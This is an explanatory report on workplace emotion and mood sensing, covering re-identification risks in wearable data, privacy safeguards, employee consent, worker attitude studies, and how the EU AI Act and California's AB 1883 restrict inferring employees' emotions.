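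In *Physical Engagement in Face-to-Face Interaction Is Associated with Depressive Symptoms*, Lee, Sato and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between colleagues at work. They used data from 2009, when 449 employees of ten Japanese organisations wore Hitachi badges for an average of 11.5 days. For each face-to-face conversation, the researchers measured how much more often each person's upper body moved than in the half hour before. Each employee also once answered 20 questions about depressive symptoms during the past week.

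Employees who moved more while talking tended to have conversation partners with fewer depressive symptoms. The correlation was −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. But the symptom score was averaged over all of an employee's partners, typically about 24 people, so the correlation doesn't show which of them were depressed.

To expose one employee, someone would have to infer her symptoms of depression from how her colleagues moved when they talked to her. The correlation between the two was only −0.096, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in symptoms. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, a program that used this correlation to pick the more depressed of two employees would be right 53% of the time. For the 115 employees who were most often among their colleagues' main contacts, the correlation was −0.22, and the program would be right 57% of the time.

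Lee and colleagues report no correlation between employees' own movement and their own symptoms, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a correlation of −0.24 with a p-value of 0.36. With 449 people, a correlation of −0.24 would have a p-value far below 0.001, while a p-value of 0.36 would fit a correlation of about −0.04. If −0.24 is correct, employees' own movement correlates about as strongly with their own symptoms as with their partners' symptoms, and the study's main conclusion is wrong.

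The same people also appear in many colleagues' averages, so the observations aren't independent, and the study can't show what causes the link. It suggests that colleagues' movements contain a little information about a person's mental health, but far too little to judge anyone by. An employer who bought a "wellbeing score" based on the study might not know how little it reveals about each person.

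### Identity and health in the recordings

Individual recordings reveal much more than team averages. In *Slice it up*, Lange, Christen and colleagues (2023) took unnamed wristband recordings of 15 people from a stress experiment and tried to match a short extract from a known person to the right recording. Their program cut each recording into overlapping slices as long as the extract. It compared the slices with the extract using dynamic time warping, which is also used to measure synchrony, and chose the recording with the closest slice. The best version of the method identified all 15 people without any training.

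The extracts came from the same recordings that the program searched, so each person was wearing the same wristband on the same day, although the researchers removed the data on either side of each extract. Matching recordings from different days would be harder. The tests with more people used artificial data. Adding noise to the signals made people much harder to identify but only moderately reduced the accuracy of stress detection.

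Rahmani (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, tested a more realistic attack on electrical recordings of the heart from 109 people. The attacker had only partial knowledge, and some of the people they were looking for were not in the database. The method identified people with 85% accuracy, but it also matched 15.6% of those who weren't in the database to someone who was. An employer who relied on a false match could attribute a stranger's heart data to an employee.

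Other signals can identify people too. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026) uses the pulse signal from a wearable device to confirm who is wearing it. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) cites studies that identified people with more than 94% accuracy from the movements of their headsets and controllers. Even the sensing chairs, which capture no faces or voices, can roughly measure a sitter's weight.

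An employer usually knows who wore which wristband, so the risk of someone being identified from a recording matters most when recordings leave the company. If a vendor shares "anonymous" meeting data with researchers, someone with a sample of data from an employee's fitness app might be able to find that employee's recording.

Health information is a concern even if the recordings stay in the company. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) used data from about 162,000 people with Apple Watches and iPhones to compare a model of pulse recordings with a model of 27 everyday measures, such as steps, walking speed and resting heart rate. The table shows some of the results as AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

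| What the model had to detect | Pulse recordings | Everyday measures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.873 | 0.864 | 0.921 |
| Diabetes | 0.829 | 0.765 | 0.828 |
| Respiratory infection | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.763 |

The pulse model also estimated people's age with an average error of 2.9 years and distinguished men from women almost perfectly (0.997). *A Foundation Model for Wearable Movement Data in Mental Health Research* (2024) used a week of movement data to predict depression, sleep problems and psychiatric medication use.

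These results come from people who wore a device for days or years, so they don't show what a single 40-minute meeting reveals. But an employee who wears a company wristband every working day builds up a similar record. The employer may have collected the data to measure mood, but could also search it for signs of pregnancy before the employee has told anyone. A model with an AUC of 0.921 still makes many mistakes, and a false suspicion of pregnancy could also affect a promotion.

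### Which safeguard removes which exposure

A company can choose among several safeguards, but most of them deal with only one or two of the three points of exposure.

| Safeguard | Recordings | Individual estimates | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | No effect | No effect | Hides small teams, but subtraction can still work in larger ones |
| No individual scores for managers | No effect | Managers can't see them, but the system may store them | No effect |
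| Processing on each person's device | Stay on the device | Leave the device if it sends a score | No effect |
| Encrypted addition | No effect | Nobody sees them in the central system | No effect |
| Deletion after the meeting | At risk only until then | At risk only until then | Stays available if the company keeps a history |
| Noise added to the average | No effect | No effect | Limits what it reveals about one person, at a high cost in small teams |

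Processing data on a person's own device protects the recordings best, as long as the device deletes them afterwards. This suits wristbands better than cameras or microphones that record a whole room, because the employer owns the computer that processes the room recordings. On-device processing is not enough if the devices help to train a shared model. Fioretto and colleagues describe how the updates that devices send during this training can contain enough information to reconstruct the original data with high accuracy.

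Encrypted addition lets a system calculate a team's total without seeing any individual score. In a simple version, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its score and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel out in the total, but each message looks random. The published average is as exact as before, so the manager could still find Maya's score by subtracting one average from another.

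Deletion has to include old averages, because a history of 50 meetings makes subtraction much more accurate. Adding noise to the average doesn't protect the data on the server if someone hacks it, as NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* points out.

Employees' individual privacy controls may not cover team scores. In Viva Insights, people can opt out of having their work patterns appear in data about individuals, but the opt-out doesn't apply to aggregated results, according to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*.

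For a meeting of four or five people, the best combination would be to process the data on personal devices, combine it with encrypted addition, and delete everything when the meeting ends. These steps don't limit what the average itself reveals. Adding noise would make the average useless and a minimum group size would hide it, so the remaining option is to show it only to the people in the room. They could still work out something about each other, particularly if one of them leaves early.

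### Harm to the group

Even perfect protection for individuals would not prevent an employer from harming a whole group. Suppose the average mood in an office of 200 people falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after employees start discussing a union. With ε = 1, the noise is only 0.014, so the fall is easy to see. Management could respond by moving work to another site. Everyone in the office would suffer, including people who were happy, even though nobody had learned any individual's score.

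*An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) argues that privacy protection should cover sensitive information about groups as well as individuals, because someone can manipulate a community without identifying its members. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that used Facebook data to target voters.

Others keep the two problems separate. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 11 of 13 experts agreed that disclosing a trait is a meaningful privacy risk only for people whose data are in the dataset, and that protecting groups requires a broader ethical framework. One expert disagreed and one was unsure. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) gives the example of Montana, where 89.4% of respondents reported their race as white only, so anyone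 can guess a resident's answer with high confidence without seeing it. If that violated privacy, a large share of ordinary statistics would too.

People outside the field also seem divided. In interviews for *Comprehension from Chaos* (2022), participants were generally somewhat more comfortable with inferences about groups than about individuals, but one of their main worries was that such inferences could lead to discrimination against a group.

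Whether or not this counts as a privacy problem, adding more noise is not a practical solution. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that a system with a privacy parameter of ε for one person has a parameter of kε for a group of k people. To hide the mood of all 200 employees as well as it hides one person's, the system would need 200 times as much noise. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 2.8 on a scale two points wide, which would make the office's average meaningless. An employer who wants to keep the average useful can only prevent this kind of harm by restricting its use, for example by letting facilities staff use it to find badly ventilated offices but barring managers from using it to decide which site to close.

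## Consent and the experience of being sensed

Suppose an email asks the four colleagues to agree to the sensing chairs in their meeting room, and all four click "I agree". Whether this is meaningful consent depends on what they knew when they clicked and what would have happened to anyone who refused.

### What valid consent requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign that a person agrees to the processing of their data. People must also be able to withdraw their consent. The main official commentary on these conditions is *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

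Consent requires at least a statement or a clear action, so an employer should not treat sitting down in a sensing chair as agreement.

Informing people properly is harder. The four colleagues would need to know what the chairs record, what the program infers from it, who sees the result and how long the company keeps the data. They would also need to know how often the readings are wrong, but for most systems nobody has measured this on teams like theirs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill on workplace surveillance, many workers know that their employer monitors them but not how much, or what it does with the information.

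Consent must also be specific to a purpose, but sensor data are easy to reuse for another. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) describes a rare long-running case. From November 2021 to May 2024, four ceiling cameras filmed an open-plan office of about 60 desks at a Chinese technology company. Software estimated how likely each visible face was to show each of seven expressions. The company had started the programme to monitor wellbeing, before the research began. Its yearly notice to staff said it could also use the data for "internal management" and anonymised research. Sun later used the data to try to predict which employees would leave, which someone who agreed to wellbeing monitoring might not have expected.

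The prediction hardly worked. One model reached an AUC of 0.79, but Sun found that it relied on patterns linked to how long people had been employed. A method that corrects for this scored 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. A manager who saw only the 0.79 could have used it to decide whom to stop investing in.

A lawsuit against Meta also concerns an employer's use of monitoring data, though the data were about productivity, not mood. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports that 26 employees accuse the company of scoring them on keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, then using the scores to choose whom to lay off. A judge declined to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case.

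If the sensor is a wristband, withdrawing consent is simple for future meetings but not for past ones. If Maya withdraws and the company recalculates an old team average without her, anyone who remembers the original figure can work out her score by subtraction. If the company keeps the original average, it still includes her data. Sharing data makes withdrawal harder. Sun promises to process requests within 30 days and to send other researchers a list of the people whose data they may no longer use, but this works only if everyone with a copy complies.

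### Why European authorities doubt employees' consent

The EDPB's main doubt is whether employees can consent freely. Consent is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it. Employees depend on their employer for their income, so they may fear the consequences of refusing even if nobody has threatened them. For example, the EDPB considers it unlikely that employees could respond freely to a request to switch on cameras at work. It concludes that consent "cannot and should not" be the legal basis for most processing of employees' data.

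The EDPB's predecessor, WP29, had already written that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". The UK regulator's guidance reflects the same position, according to the law firm Birketts in an article about a Greek fine on PwC for unlawfully processing employee data.

The EDPB allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. There is rarely an equivalent alternative to a meeting. If the team is choosing a delivery date, a colleague who leaves the room protects her data but loses her say in the decision. To avoid this, the employer would have to move the whole meeting to a room without sensors or switch them off for everyone.

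The EDPB says that even valid consent can't justify collecting data that the stated purpose doesn't require. For example, a company that wants to find badly ventilated rooms can measure air quality instead of its employees' pulses.

Employees describe pressure to agree that a consent form doesn't remove. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) draws on six focus groups with 15 people from ten organisations. Participants discussed an imaginary app that would infer wellbeing from a work computer and a wearable sensor. Use would be optional, but managers would encourage it. Several participants thought employees might agree so as not to disappoint their manager or damage the relationship. Another saw no problem as long as the company offered the app to everyone instead of singling people out.

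The researchers also suggested a meeting in which employees could raise concerns with their manager and a developer. One participant said that attending would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another, who is autistic, would not tell a manager their real objection because that would mean disclosing their autism. The participants were highly educated and mostly worked in technology, so these examples illustrate how pressure can work but not how common it is. People with less secure jobs may well feel more pressure.

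### One refusal in a shared room

Even a free refusal may not stop the measurement. What it can achieve depends on the sensor.

| Sensor | If one of four colleagues refuses | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband | She doesn't wear one | The team's reading, which a manager may apply to her as well |
| Sensing chair | She brings an ordinary chair | The team's reading, and everyone can see which chair is hers |
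| Table microphone | Software can try to remove her voice | The microphone still picks it up |
| Ceiling camera | Software can skip her face | The camera still films her |

The company in Sun's study asked employees for consent every year. Sun left out the data of those who declined and reports no adverse consequences for them. But software of this kind has to find and recognise a person's face before it can skip it. The company also kept the raw video, which would have shown everyone in view, for 30 days.

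Sun also excluded each new employee's first four weeks, since people on probation have the most to lose, but later used those weeks to check the results. The cameras had still recorded the new employees. A university ethics board exempted the study, partly because it added little risk to the monitoring already in place. This reasoning does not cover the monitoring itself.

Refusal is also visible, because a colleague without a wristband stands out in a room where three others are wearing one. A participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study argued that managers should never know who has signed up, because that knowledge can change what people regard as normal. It is hard to see how an employer could keep this from managers in a meeting of four.

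Guests have even less chance to make an informed choice. A client who visits for an hour hasn't read the yearly notice and would have to decide at the door. She may find it easier to refuse than employees would, but a supplier hoping for a contract may not. Remote participants can switch off their cameras, but they may not know that sensors in the meeting room chairs are recording how their colleagues react to them. If they leave the camera on, it can also film other people in their home.

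### What people expect of such systems

Most research on attitudes asks people to imagine being sensed. In the largest survey, the Pew Research Center questioned a representative sample of 11,004 US adults in December 2022. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of them opposed employers using face recognition to analyse workers' expressions, and 9% were in favour.

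The respondents did not reject all monitoring. More people favoured than opposed using face recognition to record attendance (45% to 35%) and using AI to monitor driving on company trips (43% to 34%). So the objection to reading expressions goes beyond a dislike of cameras or AI. People working for pay were more likely than others to oppose each of the survey's three uses of face recognition, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of face recognition in the workplace*. In the same survey, 73% expected the technology to misinterpret expressions.

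When asked about AI that collects and analyses information on how people do their jobs, 81% of survey respondents thought workers would feel inappropriately watched. They were predicting other people's feelings, and the survey is now four years old. It also didn't cover team averages, which people might mind less.

*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, analyses answers from 395 US adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample balanced by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers added 106 people of colour, transgender or non-binary people, or people with experience of mental illness, because they may face a greater risk of harm. Everyone first rated how comfortable they would be with an employer detecting their emotions from speech or video for 14 purposes, such as diagnosing mental illness early. They then described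 any benefits and concerns in their own words. The table shows some of the subjects they raised.

| Benefit or concern | Share who raised it |
|---|---|
| More awareness of employees' wellbeing and support for it | 30.6% |
| Earlier detection of health problems | 15.9% |
| Better management of performance and workload | 15.4% |
| Safety at work | 10.9% |
| Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Wrong readings | 36.0% |
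| Unfair decisions about jobs, benefits or promotion | 33.4% |
| Bias against marginalised groups | 15.9% |

About 32% of respondents saw no benefit to themselves, despite having just read a list of apparently helpful purposes. The percentages count only what people chose to write, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. Only 3.5% said they would refuse, for example by quitting or turning down a job, while 7.6% expected to change their behaviour to suit the system. One respondent called employees' consent "largely illusory" because employers already have so much control, and Corvite and colleagues point out that many people can't afford to leave a job.

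### What people report about real systems

Much less evidence comes from people whose employers have analysed their emotions. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers in 2021, for about 90 minutes each. Six said their employer used emotion AI: three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The other nine imagined that the workplace monitoring they already knew could also detect their emotions.

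The study uses the idea of emotional labour, producing or suppressing feelings because the job requires it. One customer service representative said that when the software rated her as not "perky" enough, it prompted her to smile more. She found this exhausting. The teacher's employer measured her performance partly by her tone of voice and facial expressions during online lessons. She controlled both, partly to hide her disagreement with a lesson plan. She said the employer warned teachers that they might not be rehired if they expressed themselves in the wrong way.

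People manage their expressions both to meet the employer's demands and to keep their feelings to themselves, which makes the readings less accurate. Roemmich and colleagues call the privacy these people are protecting "emotional privacy". Participants distinguished it from having something to hide. One of the nine without experience of the technology didn't think anyone needed to know even that she was happy at work.

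The healthcare aide described a colleague whose employer questioned her about negative emotions the software had detected. The colleague felt forced to reveal that she was pregnant, and eventually left after the employer told her to improve or quit. The software may have been right that she felt bad, and better accuracy would not have protected her.

Only one of the six said his employer had asked for consent. He worked at a call centre that analysed webcam recordings, and said that everyone had to sign the form to keep their job and that a colleague who refused had to leave. This is the kind of pressure the EDPB expects, although it's one person's account of one employer.

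Six interviews can show that such things happen, but not how often. The researchers relied on participants' own descriptions of the technology. They recruited people who knew of monitoring in general instead of advertising for people with views on emotion recognition, which should have made the sample less one-sided. Both groups raised similar themes, so the imagined scenarios seem to have captured some real concerns. But the accounts are mostly about individuals dealing with customers, pupils or patients, and having a team's mood read in a meeting might feel different.

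A newer study found that employees reacted more mildly to readings about someone else. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, spent a week at a Chinese power company's call centre and interviewed 13 employees. The centre's software transcribed calls and labelled customers' emotions. One employee said the software judged emotions by volume and often mistook a normal voice for a bad attitude. Most ignored the labels, since they could hear the customer themselves. They valued the transcripts, and one had used them to finish a call when his headset failed. The researchers had no usage logs to confirm what people said. Employees can't as easily ignore a reading that is about them and that their manager has.

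Employees also experience ordinary monitoring less negatively than the opinion surveys might suggest. Workplace Insight's *Workplace monitoring is a fact of working life in the US* describes a later Pew study in which 54% of employees said their employer tracked when they started and finished work, and many did not find the monitoring excessive. People may get used to monitoring, or they may object mainly to certain kinds. Recording when someone arrives is very different from estimating how they feel, so these answers don't show that employees would come to accept mood sensing.

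### The case for voluntary sensing

Some workers want the help that mood sensing is meant to provide. In the study by Corvite and colleagues, a man who worked full-time hoped a system could alert his employer when he was overworked and burnt out. Another participant, who had a mental health condition, thought a system might detect a relapse before they noticed it themselves. A production team leader interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents with dangerous machinery, though she feared that software would misread her face, as people often did. These hopes usually depended on the employer using the information to help. They are evidence that workers have unmet needs, but not that mood sensing meets those needs.

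Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, argues in Human Resources Director that listening to employees is importantly different from monitoring them. In his example of listening, a company tells staff that it will analyse the chat of a quarterly webinar for general themes, and nobody faces consequences for what they wrote. He advises employers to earn trust by acting on survey results before they collect data passively. The advice is sensible, though Qualtrics sells tools for employee feedback. Even with these precautions, averages from small teams can expose individuals, and employees have to trust that the company won't impose consequences later.

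The best practical support for voluntary sensing comes from trials that kept the readings private. In the Novecs trial, office workers saw only their own smiles and posture, and most of those who finished were willing to use such a program again. But they had volunteered, and many others had dropped out. The trial shows that some people accept sensing when nobody else sees the data, but not that they would accept a display for the whole team or that either approach would improve their wellbeing.

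### Deciding together

One person's consent is weak protection, so employees could decide as a group. Participants in a study by Chowdhary and colleagues suggested that several workers meet the manager and developer together, so that no one has to object alone. They also wanted an outside body to hold the employer to its promises, and one gave European works councils as an example.

Employees elect a works council to represent them. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Where a council exists, the employer needs its agreement, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. The council could insist that a mood display keep no history and send nothing to managers, and a trade union could negotiate similar terms in a collective agreement. Representatives can also hire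 experts to check a vendor's error rates, which is hard for an employee deciding alone whether to consent.

Under a collective agreement, a majority can accept sensing on behalf of people who would refuse it. People whose faces or movements the software often misreads have more to lose than their colleagues. An agreement would protect them better if it also gave every team member the right to have the sensors switched off without giving a reason. No agreement can legalize a practice that a statute bans.

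Another option is to require everyone's consent, as California already does for recording confidential conversations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, nobody may electronically record such a conversation without the consent of all parties, including any guests. If one person in a confidential meeting objects, a table microphone must stay off. The rule covers communication, so it would probably not apply to a chair that measures only weight.

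Unanimity becomes harder to reach as teams grow. If each person has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, a team of four will be unanimous 66% of the time and a team of eight 43% of the time. Requiring unanimity also puts more pressure on the last holdout to agree, because one person's refusal affects everyone. An anonymous vote would help, but in a team of four, each colleague who voted yes knows that the refusal came from one of the other three.

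Employees could also control the data themselves. Novecs worked this way for individuals, and a team could do the same with wristbands that combine their readings for a shared display and then delete them. The employer would pay for the devices but have no access to the readings. One participant in the focus groups suggested that employers give each employee $500 to spend on health technology or a gym membership, without finding out which they chose. People who want to track their mood could then do so, and nobody would have to explain why they didn't.

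## What European and Californian law prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. The ban has no exception for employees who consent, so the four colleagues' agreement would not make a banned mood display legal. California has passed a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law mentions teams or moods, so it is partly unclear how they apply to systems that estimate a group's mood.

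### The European ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits companies from selling, putting into service or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2021 proposal didn't include this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

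Recital 44 of the Act explains the prohibition. It says that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person is not consistent, so emotion recognition has limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and others found the same weaknesses in facial expressions as signs of emotion. The recital also refers to the imbalance of power at work, where an intrusive system can lead to unfair treatment, a concern that more accurate sensors would not remove.

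The most detailed official interpretation of the EU's AI Act is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, published in February 2025 and available in all EU languages since July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The ban applies to vendors as well as employers, so companies may not sell systems in the EU that read employees' emotions.

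The ban also applies only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission takes this condition from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The Commission interprets biometric data broadly, to include faces, voices, posture, movement, typing rhythm and heartbeats. Its examples don't include skin conductance, but the Act's definition of biometric data covers physiological characteristics in general.

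Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, and detecting a visible expression does not by itself break the law. A program may count someone's smiles, but it may not infer from them that the person is happy. Novecs, which showed office workers their own smiles and nods without interpreting them, would probably be legal.

The European Commission also interprets "workplace" broadly, to include physical and virtual spaces. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. It doesn't protect customers, so a call centre may analyse callers' voices to help its staff deal with angry people, but it may not track the staff's emotions.

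The Commission's examples include AI that monitors "the emotional tone in hybrid work teams" by inferring emotions from the voices and images in video calls, which is very close to a mood display for meetings. The Commission considers this illegal, even though the usual purpose is to prevent conflict and make people more aware of each other.

In another example, a call centre may use emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results don't reach the human resources department and don't affect the person's assessment, promotion or working relationship. The Act contains no exception for training, so a court might disagree. A display that a supervisor can see in the meeting room would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

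#### Medical and safety exceptions

Employers can't avoid the ban by describing mood sensing as a wellbeing programme. The European Commission limits the exception for therapeutic uses to certified medical devices, and excludes general stress monitoring and systems for detecting burnout or depression at work. An employer could use emotion recognition to assist an autistic employee, for example, but not to find out how satisfied or motivated the staff are.

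The safety exception covers risks to life and health but not to property. An employer may measure anxiety or boredom where a lapse would be dangerous, such as in work with hazardous machines or chemicals, but may not use the same data to judge employees' performance. The measurement must be strictly necessary, and the employer must consider less intrusive methods. The Commission adds in a footnote that such systems also need consent under data protection law, although the EU's data protection authorities doubt that employees can give it freely.

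Neither exception would cover a meeting about a delivery date. The "anxiety score" in Microsoft's patent would probably also be illegal in an ordinary European office.

#### Fines and later changes

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The 7% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

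The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, but left the ban on emotion recognition at work unchanged. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the two prohibitions the regulation added to Article 5, which concern sexual images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026.

The amendment matters more for emotion recognition systems that aren't banned. These usually count as "high-risk", so they must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The amendment postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that lawfully use emotion recognition have had to tell people about it. Telling employees doesn't make a prohibited system lawful, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points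 out.

### Can a team score escape the ban?

The Act refers to the emotions of "a natural person", meaning an individual human. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a later article in the same series, notes that the definition of emotion recognition seems to leave out groups. A vendor could therefore argue that a system reporting only a team's mood is legal.

The European Commission gives this argument some support. It says the ban does not cover a crowd control system that analyses the general noise and mood at a place, such as an airport, without inferring any particular person's emotions. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* adds that the prohibitions should be read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest penalties.

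The ban on using biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as race or political opinion covers only systems that categorise them "individually". It doesn't apply when a system categorises a whole group without looking at individuals, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A vendor could also argue that inferring a group's mood should be treated the same way, but the comparison may work against the vendor because the ban on inferring emotions doesn't contain the word "individually".

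There is a stronger argument that many team scores are illegal. The Act prohibits inferring emotions, whether or not anyone sees the result. A program that estimates each colleague's valence and then averages the estimates has inferred individual people's emotions, even if the manager sees only the average.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, takes a similar view of audiences. In one example, cameras at a concert analyse voices, faces and movements to find areas where the mood is becoming aggressive. The Commission classifies this as emotion recognition because the system examines individuals' emotions to assess the audience's mood. In another example, a smartwatch estimates its wearer's mood, and the Commission says it doesn't matter whether only the wearer sees the result.

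Splitting the system into parts might not help a company avoid the ban either. The draft treats connected AI components with a joint purpose as one system, so that companies can't avoid the high-risk rules through clever design. This principle doesn't directly concern the ban, but a court could apply similar reasoning to a wristband that estimates each person's mood and a separate program that averages the results.

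A score calculated from individual estimates is therefore probably illegal. The law is less clear on methods that don't have to assign a mood to a particular person. These include models that estimate the group's mood directly, like the graph neural network of Prabhu and colleagues, and programs that average everyone's movements before estimating anything.

The size of the group may then matter. Calling a stadium of 40,000 people "tense" reveals very little about any one of them. In a meeting of four, the manager knows exactly whom the label describes, and an extreme average can show that all four were unhappy. The Commission's example of general mood at a place fits the stadium much better than the meeting, but no court appears to have ruled on whether group size matters.

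### Mood, tiredness and written words

The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines distinguish mood from emotion. Psychologists do, but a vendor would have a weak defence if it claimed that a display of lasting tension shows a mood and so isn't covered. The Commission wants emotions interpreted broadly and doesn't accept calling anger an "attitude" as a way around the ban. Its smartwatch example is a "mood monitor" that detects whether someone is sad, curious, happy or bored. It also counts "emotional arousal" in an example about students, so removing valence from a display wouldn't necessarily make it legal.

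Fatigue is a more promising loophole. The Commission includes boredom in the ban but excludes fatigue, although a movement sensor may not be able to tell them apart. A vendor could change the word on the display from "bored" to "low energy" and say that the system detects fatigue. Regulators could check this by looking at the labels used in training. If the model learned from people who reported boredom, the system would still be inferring boredom under the new label.

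The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that the ban may apply to a vendor who puts a product on the market if the product is able to infer emotions. An employer who leaves the function switched off would have a better defence than the vendor.

The ban doesn't cover written text, according to both of the Commission's documents, because the words themselves aren't biometric data. An employer could analyse the words in a chat message for signs of frustration, but couldn't infer frustration from the speed and rhythm of the typing.

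Speech transcripts are harder to classify. They come from voice recordings, but a program that receives only the words has no access to tone or pitch, so it is probably outside the ban. Including hesitations and speaking time, as Murray's model did, would be riskier because these describe how a person speaks.

The definition of biometric data is disputed. In the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the term covers only data that allow or confirm someone's identification. The AI Act omits this condition, but under its Recital 14 the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court adopted the GDPR's definition, data from a sensing chair might fall outside the ban because they reveal too little about who is sitting there. Pulse recordings might still be covered, since researchers have used them to identify people. The Commission uses the AI Act's broader definition, but the Future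 of Privacy Forum thinks the conflict needs clarifying.

### The data protection route

Most of these questions don't arise under the GDPR because it covers all personal data, including chat messages. It also allowed regulators to act against emotion recognition before the AI Act existed.

In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and ordered it to stop. The authority found that the bank had breached several GDPR principles, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

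A company can process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the effects on the people concerned. The Hungarian authority stressed that employees need a separate assessment, because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. A bank that has weighed its interests against those of its customers can't assume the result also holds for its staff.

The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and didn't explicitly classify them as biometric. Its reasoning could therefore apply to data from a sensing chair or to a transcript. It also applies to the individual recordings behind a team average, even if a court decides that the AI Act doesn't cover team scores. An employer would have to explain why it needs to measure the team's mood when it could ask people how the meeting is going.

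This route is less predictable than a ban because each employer can argue that its interests are stronger or its system less intrusive, and authorities in other countries don't have to follow the Hungarian decision.

### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data. A surveillance tool is almost any device or program that collects data about employees, so the law also applies to sensors that employees know about. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026).

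The Californian law goes further than the EU's in one respect, because its text doesn't limit the ban to biometric data. It therefore also covers inferring an employee's emotions from chat messages. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), describes the law more narrowly, as a ban on using biometric data to predict workers' emotions.

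In another respect, it is narrower, because it restricts employers and not vendors. MorphCast, which moved to California after the EU's ban, could still sell emotion recognition from there, but Californian employers won't be able to use it on their staff.

AB 1883 is unclear about whether employers may infer emotions for safety reasons. It says it doesn't prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban, which an employer could read as permission. The April 2026 version explicitly ruled this out, but lawmakers later changed the wording. Barnes & Thornburg reads the final text more strictly, to mean that even safety tools may not infer emotions. The law has no medical exception, but it exempts some aircraft, space and defence work where federal rules or contracts make a surveillance tool reasonably necessary.

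The penalty is up to $500 per violation, much less than the EU's maximum fine. The total depends on what counts as one violation, which the law doesn't define. Suppose a company uses an illegal mood display in 200 meetings of four people each. The maximum penalty would be $500 if all the meetings count as one violation, $100,000 if each meeting counts as one, and $400,000 if each person in each meeting does.

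California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and ask a court for an injunction and punitive damages. The April version would have let workers and their representatives enforce it as well. Under the final text, an employee may recover the penalty, but it is unclear whether employees can sue on their own.

#### Are pulse and sweat neural data?

AB 1883 defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the activity of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system and "is not inferred from nonneural information". The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is all the other nerves, including those that control the sweat glands.

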